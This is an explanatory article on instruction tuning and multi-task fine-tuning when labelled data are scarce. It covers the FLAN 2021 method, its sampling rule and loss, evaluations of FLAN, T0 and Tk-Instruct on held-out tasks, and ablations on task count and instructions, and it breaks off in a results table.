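# Instruction tuning and multi-task fine-tuning (FLAN) when labelled data are scarce

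## What instruction tuning is and what counts as scarce data

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks at once, using examples that each pair an instruction in ordinary language with the correct answer. A team at Google described the method under that name in 2021, with a model called FLAN, and found that the tuned model usually did better than the untuned model on kinds of task missing from its training.

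Instruction tuning is of most interest when labels are scarce. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email, a diagnosis code on a discharge letter, or the French version of an English sentence. Labels take money and expert time to produce, and for most new tasks few people have collected any. But plenty of labelled data already exists for other tasks. Instruction tuning trains a model on that data in the hope that it will help with the target task, the one with few labels of its own.

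### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets these parameters by running the network over an enormous amount of raw text and repeatedly adjusting them to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning and credits it with removing much of the need for large labelled datasets in individual tasks.

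Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal from its training text but has only been trained to continue text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked their base model to translate "The dog runs" into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Much larger models do this too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model of the same size with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

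Before 2021, developers had two main ways to get useful work out of a base model, fine-tuning and prompting, and Bosma and Wei (2021) describe the drawbacks of each in *Introducing FLAN*. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. It needs many labels, and because it changes the parameters, the developer has to store a separate copy of the model for every task. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user words the task so that the right answer is a natural continuation: to classify a film review, one writes "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is" and checks whether the model adds "positive" or "negative". This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no solved examples, and in-context learning if it contains a few. Prompting needs hardly any labels, but someone has to find a wording that resembles the pretraining text, and for some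 tasks there may not be a good one.

Instruction tuning combines fine-tuning with prompting. The developer fine-tunes the model once, on a broad mixture of tasks written as instructions, and users then prompt the result. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that instruction tuning, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights (its parameters). Multi-task fine-tuning is a wider category that covers any supervised training of one model on many labelled tasks, whether or not they are written as instructions.

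Someone with a target task can use an instruction-tuned model in two ways. They can describe the task in words and rely on the model to do it, which requires no labels. Or they can fine-tune the model again on whatever labels they have, hoping it is a better starting point than a model without instruction tuning. Evidence that one approach works is only weak evidence that the other does.

### The FLAN 2021 procedure, step by step

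Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. It was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% in English.

Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have been expensive, so the team converted 62 datasets that other researchers had already published. They sorted these into 12 clusters by type of task. Translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis each had a cluster. So did closed-book question answering, where the model must answer without a passage to consult, and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

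The team then wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. A template is an instruction with gaps that a program fills from the dataset's records. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For a sentiment dataset, for instance, the usual task is to judge a review, and a reversed template asks the model to write one. During training, the program picked one of the ten templates at random for each example.

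An invented record for natural language inference shows the conversion. The raw record has three fields: a premise ("The ferry runs only from May to September"), a hypothesis ("Visitors can take the ferry in January") and a label, which here is "contradiction". One of FLAN's templates turns it into this:

> The ferry runs only from May to September.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Visitors can take the ferry in January"?
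>
> OPTIONS:
> - Yes
> - It's impossible to say
> - No

The target, meaning the text that the model should produce, is "No".

Older prompt formats would have presented the same record differently. T5, an earlier Google model, got little more than the dataset's name followed by the two sentences, a format that is useless to a model that has never trained on that dataset. The GPT-3 format resembled a quiz, with the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then "true, false, or neither? answer:". Wei and colleagues aimed for roughly what one would write to a person.

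The list of options in the prompt tells the model which words to answer with. With earlier models, researchers classified by comparing the probability of "yes" with the probability of "no". But if a model spreads its probability over "yes", "certainly" and "that's right", then "yes" alone may be less probable than "no", even when the affirmative answers together are more probable. FLAN included the list only for classification tasks. For translation or summarisation, the model wrote free text.

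Next comes the mixing of the datasets, which vary a great deal in size. One of the inference datasets, CommitmentBank, has 250 training examples, while the third round of another, Adversarial NLI, has 100,459. Two separate limits apply. The team kept at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. It then sampled from the datasets in proportion to their size, but gave no credit for examples beyond the first 3,000. If dataset $d$ has $n_d$ examples, the probability of drawing the next training example from it is

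$$p_d = \frac{\min(n_d,\ 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\ 3000)}$$

Suppose the mixture had only two datasets, one of 30,000 examples and one of 2,500. Sampling in proportion to size would draw from the large one 92% of the time and from the small one 8%. With the ceiling, the weights become 3,000 and 2,500, so the shares are 55% and 45%. As a side effect, the model trains on each example in the small dataset ten times as often as each example in the large one.

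The ceiling limits how much large datasets contribute to the mixture, but it doesn't boost very small ones. A dataset with 200 training examples, mixed with 61 others that had all reached the ceiling, would supply about one training example in 900. Anyone who adds a scarce target task to such a mixture without changing the rule should expect it to make up very little of the training data.

Training itself works much as pretraining does, except that the loss, the number that training tries to make small, covers only the answer. Write $x$ for the instruction with its input, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, and $\theta$ for the parameters. In the standard form that Xiao and Zhu give for this kind of fine-tuning, the loss on one example is

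$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term depends on the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, given the instruction and the preceding part of the answer. If the answer is the single token "No" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The sum excludes the instruction's tokens. Lambert explains that this masking is used so that the model learns to predict responses rather than users' questions.

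*Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total loss by the number of answer tokens in the whole dataset, so a 60-token summary contributes sixty terms and a one-token label contributes one. Because the mixing rule balances numbers of examples, tasks with long answers can still dominate what the model learns from.

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned their model for 30,000 steps on batches of 8,192 tokens, which took about 60 hours on 128 Google TPU cores. This used about 246 million tokens, around one ten-thousandth of the pretraining corpus. With so little text, instruction tuning can hardly supply much of the model's knowledge of the world.

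The team tested each model on a whole cluster of tasks that they had held out of its training. A model trained on six inference datasets will probably do well on a seventh, but that would be little evidence of how it handles new tasks. To test natural language inference, they trained a model on the other clusters only. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is close to judging whether one follows from the other. Testing another cluster meant training another model, so "FLAN" is a family of models with slightly different training sets. A held-out task is one that the developers excluded from instruction tuning in this way, and a held-in task is one they included.

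### What "scarce" can mean

Researchers use "low-resource" for very different kinds of data shortage. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three things that may be missing: labels for the task, raw text in the language or domain, and auxiliary data such as dictionaries, translation systems or labels from a related task. A finer division into five situations helps in judging instruction tuning.

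- There are no labels for the target task. All the user can offer is a description of it.
- There are tens of labels. They fit into a prompt, or they can train a small number of added parameters. Wei and colleagues ran one such test with 32 examples.
- There are hundreds or thousands of labels, enough for ordinary fine-tuning but few enough that the starting point may still matter. CommitmentBank, with its 250 examples, sits at the low end. Recognizing Textual Entailment, another inference dataset, has 2,490.
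- The domain has little public text. Hospital notes are the usual case: hospitals hold millions of them and can publish almost none, so a general model may have read very few.
- The language has little text. Hedderich and colleagues cite Yongning Na, a Sino-Tibetan language with about 40,000 speakers, for which researchers had 3,000 written sentences, none of them labelled.

These shortages overlap. A hospital in a country whose language has few speakers may be short of labels, domain text and general text all at once.

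Researchers have no agreed threshold for scarce data. In the studies surveyed by Hedderich and colleagues, one team's annotators labelled one or two thousand words for grammatical tagging in the two hours they were given, while another team described a text-generation task with 350,000 labelled examples as low-resource. Harder tasks need more labels, and the same number can give better results in one language family than in another. Hedderich and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat scarcity as a spectrum and test their methods at several points along it. In work from before 2020, simple non-neural methods did better than neural ones on very small datasets but worse once a few hundred labels were available, so testing at one size would not have shown which was better at other sizes.

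So a gain in one of the five situations does not imply a gain in another. If instruction tuning helps a model zero-shot mainly by teaching it to answer the question and stop, a few hundred labels for the target task would teach it the same thing, and the advantage would shrink or vanish as labels accumulated. If the difficulty with clinical notes is the abbreviations, training on film reviews and news summaries won't teach the model what they mean, even if it follows instructions better. The rules that split text into tokens may also suit English but break other languages into fragments. FLAN's rules came from English, which Wei and colleagues give as one reason why it translated less well out of English than into it.

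An easy way to study label scarcity is to take a large English dataset and hide most of the labels. This usefully holds everything else constant, but researchers still have clean text, a well-understood task and a base model trained on a lot of similar material, which may all be missing when scarcity is real. Hedderich and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of simulation. They cite a study of part-of-speech tagging in which methods that depended on dictionaries did far worse in languages that really lacked resources, because those languages also lacked good dictionaries.

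### From multi-task learning to current practice

Training one network on several language tasks predates large language models. Ronan Collobert and colleagues were doing it by 2011, and in 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues recast ten different tasks as question answering so that a single model could do all of them. For most of this period, researchers aimed to improve performance on the tasks they trained on. A related line of work used multi-task fine-tuning to improve later fine-tuning on a single target task. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) note in *The Flan Collection* that this second line of work did not use instructions.

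Researchers then turned to tasks outside the training mixture. UnifiedQA, released in May 2020, trained one model on question-answering datasets in several formats and reported good results on datasets it had not seen. Two collections appeared in April 2021. CrossFit gathered 159 tasks, by the count of Longpre and colleagues, to test whether training on some of them helped a model learn others faster from a few examples; it put little emphasis on instructions. Natural Instructions had only 61 tasks but gave each a detailed written description. Both used BART, a model with 140 million parameters. FLAN followed that September, using a model about a thousand times larger and instructions that were typically one sentence long. The model had to answer without being given any examples.

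A month later a mostly academic collaboration released T0, built in much the same way from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5. After that the collections grew quickly, largely by incorporating earlier ones. Super-Natural Instructions reached about 1,600 tasks in April 2022, and Google's Flan 2022, which merged most of the earlier sets, reached 1,836 that October. The counts are only roughly comparable because each group defined a task differently.

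Instruction tuning is now one stage among several. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, divides the training that follows pretraining into three methods. Instruction tuning comes first and teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then adjusts the model toward the responses people prefer. In the third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Many developers follow roughly this order. The Allen Institute for AI used it for its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that training for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 also put supervised fine-tuning first but ordered the later stages differently.

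The sequence isn't required. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as tools to use as needed.

The training data have changed more than the method has. FLAN 2021 recycled academic datasets, many of them with answers of a word or two. Han and colleagues now list the main sources as human annotation, answers written by stronger models, and data from models that improve on their own. Lambert reports that soon after the release of ChatGPT, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best available. He says large synthetic sets now work best for most tasks, and around a million prompts is enough to prepare a model well for the later stages of training. He adds that the best prompts resemble the tasks the developer cares about,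 which is somewhat at odds with FLAN's original aim of doing well on tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

In 2021 a base model had seen raw text and, at least by design, very little that resembled an instruction, so comparing it with its tuned version gave a fairly clean measure of what instruction tuning added. Ettinger and colleagues, however, deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining, before the instruction tuning stage. Comparing the "base" and "instruct" versions of such a model shows only what further instruction training adds to a model that has already had some.

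## Tests on tasks with no labelled examples

FLAN's developers tested it on types of task that they had held out of its training, and the teams behind T0 and Tk-Instruct (2022) did much the same. All three models beat their base models on most of the held-out tasks. The way each team ran its test affects how much of that gain a user with no labelled examples can expect.

### Holding out datasets and holding out clusters

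Some earlier work treated a task as new if the model had not trained on that particular dataset. Wei and colleagues used a stricter test, holding out whole clusters of similar tasks. They did so because training on one inference dataset, such as Adversarial NLI (ANLI), helps a model with another, such as Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), and a user with a really new task has no similar dataset to train on.

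Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give a rough idea of how much scores depend on which datasets are held out. They trained T0 with four task types held out, then trained two more versions on larger mixtures that included some of the held-out datasets. The score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, rose from 33.7% to 85.8% once HellaSwag was in the training data. Winogrande, where the model identifies what a pronoun refers to, was never in the training data, but its score rose from 61.7% to 66.5% when a different pronoun dataset was added. The team added several other datasets in the same step, so the pronoun dataset may not account for the whole gain.

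### FLAN 2021 against its own base model

The most informative comparison is between FLAN and LaMDA-PT, the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each FLAN score below is an average over all the templates for a dataset, which is roughly the score a user should expect from writing one sensible instruction with no labelled examples for choosing between wordings.

| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
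|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 (5 examples) | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no passage to consult) | 18.4 | 55.1 (10) | 55.0 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 (5) | 35.5 |
| E2E (turning data records into sentences) | 6.2 | 56.7 (3) | 44.8 |
| ANLI, first round | 39.6 | 39.0 (5) | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) | 79.5 | 83.7 (10) | 92.2 |

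The translation and E2E rows show overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

In the first three rows, the base model did badly without examples but caught up with FLAN once it had five or ten. It could evidently do these tasks already but needed some indication of what the user wanted. On such tasks, instruction tuning helped about as much as five or ten labelled examples would, so it matters much more to someone who has no labels than to someone who has twenty. On ANLI and StoryCloze, however, examples did little or nothing for the base model, while FLAN gained 8 and 13 points. On E2E, three examples helped the base model more than instruction tuning did.

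Even in this comparison, the models differed in their prompts as well as their tuning. The team gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had developed for GPT-3, without adjusting them. FLAN received instructions like those it had trained on, with a list of the permitted answers for classification tasks. Better prompts might well have raised the base model's scores, so the gap between the second and fourth columns probably overstates the effect of the tuning.

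### The comparison with GPT-3

FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples of the task. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples.

Both counts use the template that scored best on a development set, a set of labelled examples kept for making such choices. On CommitmentBank, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates and reached 83.9% with the chosen one. CommitmentBank's validation set has only 56 examples, so a single answer changes the score by almost two points. Webson and colleagues object that choosing a prompt this way leaks information from the evaluation data, and that the result isn't truly zero-shot. They are right for anyone who has no labels, and the average is the relevant score in that case.

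It is less clear that the choice was unfair to GPT-3, because its published scores may also have benefited from a favourable prompt. OpenAI reported 63.5% on RTE. When Webson and colleagues tested what they believed was the same model through OpenAI's public interface, it scored 58.8% with the published prompt and a median of 53%, close to guessing, with nine other prompts.

A bigger problem is that GPT-3 and FLAN differ in much besides instruction tuning. They have different sizes, and Google's pretraining corpus was almost five times as large and included a more recent copy of Wikipedia. On RTE, GPT-3 scored 63.5%, LaMDA-PT 73.3% and FLAN 78.3% on average, so about two-thirds of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 existed before tuning. On translation from French, GPT-3 scored 21.2, LaMDA-PT 7.2 and FLAN 35.5, so comparing FLAN with GPT-3 understates the gain from tuning. FLAN's win on 20 of 25 datasets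 shows that it was a strong model for its time, but it is a poor measure of what instruction tuning contributed.

### Where FLAN failed to improve

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets for commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). Most of these tasks amount to finishing an incomplete sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches this, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

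The losses among the seven datasets were mostly tiny. Scores fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande. FLAN did much worse on ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank dataset outside the seven, scoring 67.8% with no examples, compared with 87.6% for the base model with one example.

Webson and colleagues tested the explanation on T0, which had also done poorly on HellaSwag and Winogrande. They removed the instructions from the test prompts and left only the text to continue. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, so the instructions had been lowering the score, but accuracy on Winogrande hardly changed. The explanation also fits StoryCloze poorly. Choosing the right ending to a story is very close to continuing text, yet FLAN gained 13 points on that task. Redundant instructions seem to be part of the reason for the poor results, and nobody in these studies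 identified the rest.

If a task can be written as text in which the answer is the natural next word, a base model may already do it as well as an instruction-tuned one.

### T0

T0 is a useful second test of FLAN's idea because almost everything else about it was different. It has 11 billion parameters, compared with FLAN's 137 billion. Its prompts came from the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), which 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote after an open call. The pool held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and the organisers encouraged variety. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions has the user pose as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

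Google had trained a new model for each cluster of tasks it tested. Webson and colleagues trained one main model with four types of task held out together: natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). This is closer to real use, where one model has to handle whatever task it is given. To avoid choosing anything based on the held-out data, they picked the final version of the model by its scores on the training tasks and reported the median score over all prompts.

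The table compares the two models' gains on datasets used to test both. T0 was trained from T5+LM, a version of T5 with extra training in next-token prediction. T5+LM was given the same prompts as T0.

| Dataset | Guessing | LaMDA-PT to FLAN (mean over templates) | T5+LM to T0 (median over prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50 | 90.0 to 90.6 | 55.0 to 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 79.5 to 92.2 | 48.9 to 94.7 |
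| RTE | 50 | 73.3 to 78.3 | 51.8 to 81.2 |
| CommitmentBank | 33 | 42.9 to 64.1 | 33.9 to 78.6 |
| ANLI, first round | 33 | 39.6 to 47.7 | 32.9 to 44.7 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 68.3 to 67.3 | 50.7 to 60.5 |

On COPA the two tuned models finish at almost the same score, but one gained less than a point and the other nearly 36, because their base models started at very different scores. T5+LM scored at or near chance on every row, presumably because it couldn't follow the prompts well. The measured gain from instruction tuning therefore depends heavily on how badly the base model did on the test, and a large gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a lot.

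T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, all but HellaSwag and Winogrande, at about a sixteenth of the size. The team also tested it on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that researchers assembled to be difficult and unusual. T0 or one of its versions trained on more datasets beat the available base models on 13 of them, but the margins varied widely. T0 scored 55.4% to T5+LM's 31.0% on logical deduction, but only 51.8% to 50.0% on syllogisms.

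### Tk-Instruct

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the three tests, covers 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Its instructions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's. The researchers held out 12 of the task types for testing, which gave 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages. A single dataset can supply several tasks, such as answering its questions and writing new ones, so they also dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. That left 757 tasks for training the English model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 called Tk-Instruct.

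The models had to write their answers freely, and the team scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference, allowing gaps. On the English tasks the scores were:

- 28.5 for copying the answer from a random worked example, with no model involved
- 30.2 for the T5 base model, and 32.3 for T0
- 45.0 for GPT-3, and 52.1 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of it
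- 62.0 for Tk-Instruct
- 74.3 for a T5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled examples of each test task

Few papers report a figure like the last one, which shows how much labels would have helped. Instruction tuning on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between the untuned T5 and the T5 given 1,000 labels per task. In the other languages, the multilingual version scored 66.1, against 94.0 for the model with labels, so a much larger share of the benefit of labels was still missing.

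Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 with a standard prompt that contained the task definition and two worked examples, so this isn't a zero-label result. Wang and colleagues compared prompt formats on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 54.3 with the two examples and 45.0 when they trained and tested it on the definition alone. If the large model loses about as much, it would score in the low fifties for a user who has only a task description.

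T0 scored barely higher than an untuned T5 here, although it had beaten GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets in its own evaluation. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much from the prompts T0 had trained on. Having to write answers may also have hurt T0, since its own tests had let it choose among given options. Either way, T0 had learned to handle new tasks presented in a familiar way, and a test that holds out task types but keeps the same style of prompting won't reveal that it struggles with unfamiliar presentation.

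### How new the test tasks were

Researchers have to decide which tasks count as the same type, and the teams decided differently. Google dropped paraphrase datasets before testing inference. Webson and colleagues kept them, arguing that a paraphrase requires each sentence to imply the other and that almost none of the entailment examples in ANLI and RTE are paraphrases. They also cite an experiment in which a model did worse at RTE after first being trained on paraphrases. However, they held out sentence completion because it might be too close to inference. They concede that some question-answering datasets contain coreference questions, and that inspecting them all was impractical. These choices are reasonable, but no rule settles them, and each one affects the scores. Later work directly examined the separate question of how similarity between training and test tasks affects the results.

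The test items may also have appeared in the pretraining data. To check, Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining corpus for runs of roughly 13 words from each test item, then rescored FLAN on the "clean" items, those with no match. Across the datasets, scores did not tend to fall on the clean items. On RTE, FLAN scored 84.1% on all 277 items and 84.2% on the 183 clean ones. Four datasets overlapped with the corpus almost completely, and scores fell on two of them, by 6% and 11%. Among the rest, only ReCoRD and PIQA, both continuation tasks, lost more than 1%.

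This is decent evidence for datasets like RTE but almost none for those with the most overlap. Only 14 of the 1,000 items in the first round of ANLI were clean, too few to support any conclusion. For these datasets, the team argued instead that nearly all the matches were in the background passage, which came from Wikipedia, and that having seen the passage doesn't reveal whether a newly written sentence follows from it. That seems right for inference, but it would be less convincing for trivia questions, where having seen the passage may be most of what the model needs.

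Searching for copied text cannot determine whether a base model's pretraining data included a given *type* of task. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by answers, which are effectively labelled data for closed-book question answering. They suspect that such pages explain much of what base models can do without examples. Holding out a task cluster removes it only from instruction tuning, so the pretraining data may still contain similar tasks.

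### Recent pairs of base and tuned models

Developers now often release a base model together with its instruction-tuned version, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, November 2025) makes this comparison with a benchmark that tests models' knowledge of the US population. One of its questions is how likely a 16-year-old is to have used marijuana. The benchmark compares the model's probabilities with those from large national surveys. A score of 100 means the two sets of probabilities are statistically indistinguishable, and 0 means the model did no better than a trivial guess.

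The paired comparison used 94 tasks, each combining two to five characteristics such as age, sex and income. In every model family, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 3, the tuned version scored at least as well as the base version. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks and lowered it on a few. But all the models scored poorly. The best tuned model with published weights averaged 17 out of 100 when the team read its probabilities from the answers it favoured, and the best reached 33 when asked directly for a percentage. Plečko and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters little for this kind of knowledge. That fits FLAN, whose tuning used far too little text to teach the model much about the world.

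These pairs don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning as LaMDA-PT and FLAN did. Many of today's tuned models have also gone through reinforcement learning, often from human preferences. The base model, like Olmo 3's, may already have seen instruction data. Researchers who download finished models also can't hold out a cluster of tasks from tuning.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) reports much worse results for tuning. It compares base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 33 points below its base version when neither had examples, but only four points below with eight worked examples in the prompt. On MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, the base version scored higher in six of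 eight pairs.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The study counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, but a user without labels cannot tell which attempt that was. The sampling methods also differed. The base models began each attempt with a different likely first word, which makes the attempts more varied, while the tuned models sampled at random. Munjal and colleagues left a test with identical sampling to later work and make no causal claim about instruction tuning. The data may also contain an error, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B come from different developers yet have identical reported scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories. These two models also show the largest gaps in favour of the base version over the tuned one.

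## The effects of task number, instruction wording and model size

FLAN's gains could have come from the number of tasks, the instructions, the size of the model, or some combination. Its developers and others tried to separate these effects with ablations, in which they trained versions of a model that differed in only one respect and compared their scores.

### More tasks

Wei and colleagues held out natural language inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, then trained models on one to seven of the remaining task clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which contributed very little, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in only one order, largest first, so the results don't establish which clusters help most.

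Each new cluster also adds datasets, so in a second test the team kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets from each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the held-out average by almost 10%, so more datasets for familiar kinds of task also helped. Results for T0 were similar. When the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49 and then 55, the median score rose at both steps on all five held-out inference datasets.

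Longpre and colleagues covered a far wider range. They tuned T5 models of five sizes, from about 80 million parameters to 11 billion, on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full Flan 2022 collection of 1,836. Their held-out test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores rose roughly log-linearly with the number of tasks $n$:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

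Each doubling of the number of tasks therefore added about the same number of points, $b$. Going from 100 tasks to 200 improved the score about as much as going from 800 to 1,600, which takes eight times as many new tasks. Models of every size except the smallest did best with the full collection.

By contrast, scores on the eight held-in tasks, which every subset included, peaked at around 200 tasks in total and then fell. Larger models peaked later, and their scores fell less. Some of the decline may be because each held-in task received a smaller share of training as more tasks were added. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds labelled data for the target task to a huge mixture may get worse results on that task than with a mixture of a few hundred tasks.

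The number of tasks is a crude measure of a collection's usefulness. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several older collections. It scored 41.4% on MMLU with the 62 datasets of Flan 2021, but only 35.6% with Super-Natural Instructions, which has around 1,600 tasks. They also removed sources one at a time from an equally weighted mixture. Removing Super-Natural Instructions lowered the score by half a point, while removing the T0 datasets that Flan 2021 lacked lowered it by 2.6 points. Many of the tasks in Super-Natural Instructions come from the same underlying datasets and all share one format, so adding another of them probably helps much less than adding a task from a new source.

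### A model trained on a single task

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a result that seems to contradict these findings. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, a model trained on one task beat a model trained on more than 300. They used T0's training data to train 296 "experts", each on one prompt for one dataset. Each expert was a frozen 3-billion-parameter T5 with an adapter, a set of small added layers that were the only part trained. The best expert averaged 54.63% on the 11 datasets held out from T0, compared with 51.43% for the 3-billion-parameter T0.

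The team identified the best expert by testing all 296 on those same 11 datasets. Only seven beat T0, so a developer choosing at random would have had about a 1 in 42 chance of picking one that did. The best expert's score was also probably due partly to luck, because it was the highest of 296. The 13 BIG-bench tasks provide a better comparison because the team didn't use them to choose the expert. On those tasks, the expert's lead over T0 shrank from 3.20 points to 1.29, and it won on only six.

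The winning expert had trained on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, using a prompt with no instruction text. It beat T0 by 12 to 17 points on the three sentence-completion datasets, COPA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze, but averaged about a point less than T0 on the other eight datasets. Wei and colleagues had left the cluster containing Cosmos QA out of their task-number experiment because they considered it too similar to commonsense datasets like these three. T0 had also trained on Cosmos QA, but only as a small part of its mixture, so on sentence completion, training on one closely related dataset worked better than training on a broad mixture that included it.

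That advantage doesn't carry over to other kinds of task. The expert that did best on eight text-generation tasks was trained on summaries of dialogues. It scored 6.83 points higher than T0 on those tasks but 9.15 points lower on the 11 original datasets.

Jang and colleagues also tried choosing an expert automatically for each test task. Their program compared 32 unlabelled examples of the task with the experts' training examples and picked the expert with the most matches. It averaged 53.48% on the 11 datasets, two points above T0, but scored 5.37 points below T0 on the generation tasks. If the program had always picked the best expert, it would have averaged 63.37% on the 11 datasets, more than the 11-billion-parameter T0, but identifying the best expert requires labels.

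The two sets of results are compatible. Longpre and colleagues drew tasks at random, and a larger random draw is more likely to include something close to the target. Jang and colleagues picked the closest match with hindsight. A large mixture is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which training task will help. But the expert result counts against the stronger claim that the number of tasks itself is what matters. The "300" is also a generous count of tasks, since it is based on 296 prompts that came from 36 datasets.

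### Choosing the tasks by hand

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) tried to pick the useful tasks in advance from a collection of 107 and found it difficult.

One study trained a small T5 on every pair of eight task families, each with three datasets, and checked whether each family scored higher with a partner than alone. The partner lowered the score, an effect called negative transfer, in 21 of 56 comparisons, even though the model saw as much data from the original family as it would have without the partner. When the total amount of training was held fixed, the partner lowered the score in 38 of the 56. Summarisation was the most harmful partner. It cut the closed-book question-answering score from 14.7 to 7.8 and lowered other families' scores by an average of 6.9%. Commonsense and inference tasks were the best partners, with average gains of 4.7% and 4.3%.

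The team used these results to select the four most helpful task families, 48 tasks in all. They mixed these tasks into the pretraining of a new T5, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. The model scored 76.4, compared with 76.1 for a T5 pretrained without any labelled tasks. Models pretrained with random sets of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, and a model pretrained with all 107 tasks scored 79.9.

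The last figure overstates the benefit of adding tasks. The collection included SuperGLUE's own tasks, so larger selections tended to include more of the tasks used for testing. The full model also seems to have trained for about twice as many steps as the models with random sets. The experiment does show that Aribandi and colleagues gained almost nothing by selecting tasks carefully on the basis of 56 measured effects. They used no written instructions and fine-tuned on the target tasks afterwards, so their evidence concerns multi-task training as a starting point for further fine-tuning.

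They also found that adding tasks helped much more reliably with batches of 512 examples than with batches of 128. A small batch contains examples from only a few of the tasks, so each update may suit those tasks at the expense of the others.

### Instructions or just tasks

Wei and colleagues trained two more versions of FLAN to test whether it had improved simply because it trained on many tasks, with or without written instructions. One version received only the raw input, so a translation example was "The dog runs." The other received the task and dataset names before the input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." The table gives their scores on held-out clusters. Its first row gives the untuned model's average score on the same datasets.

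| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
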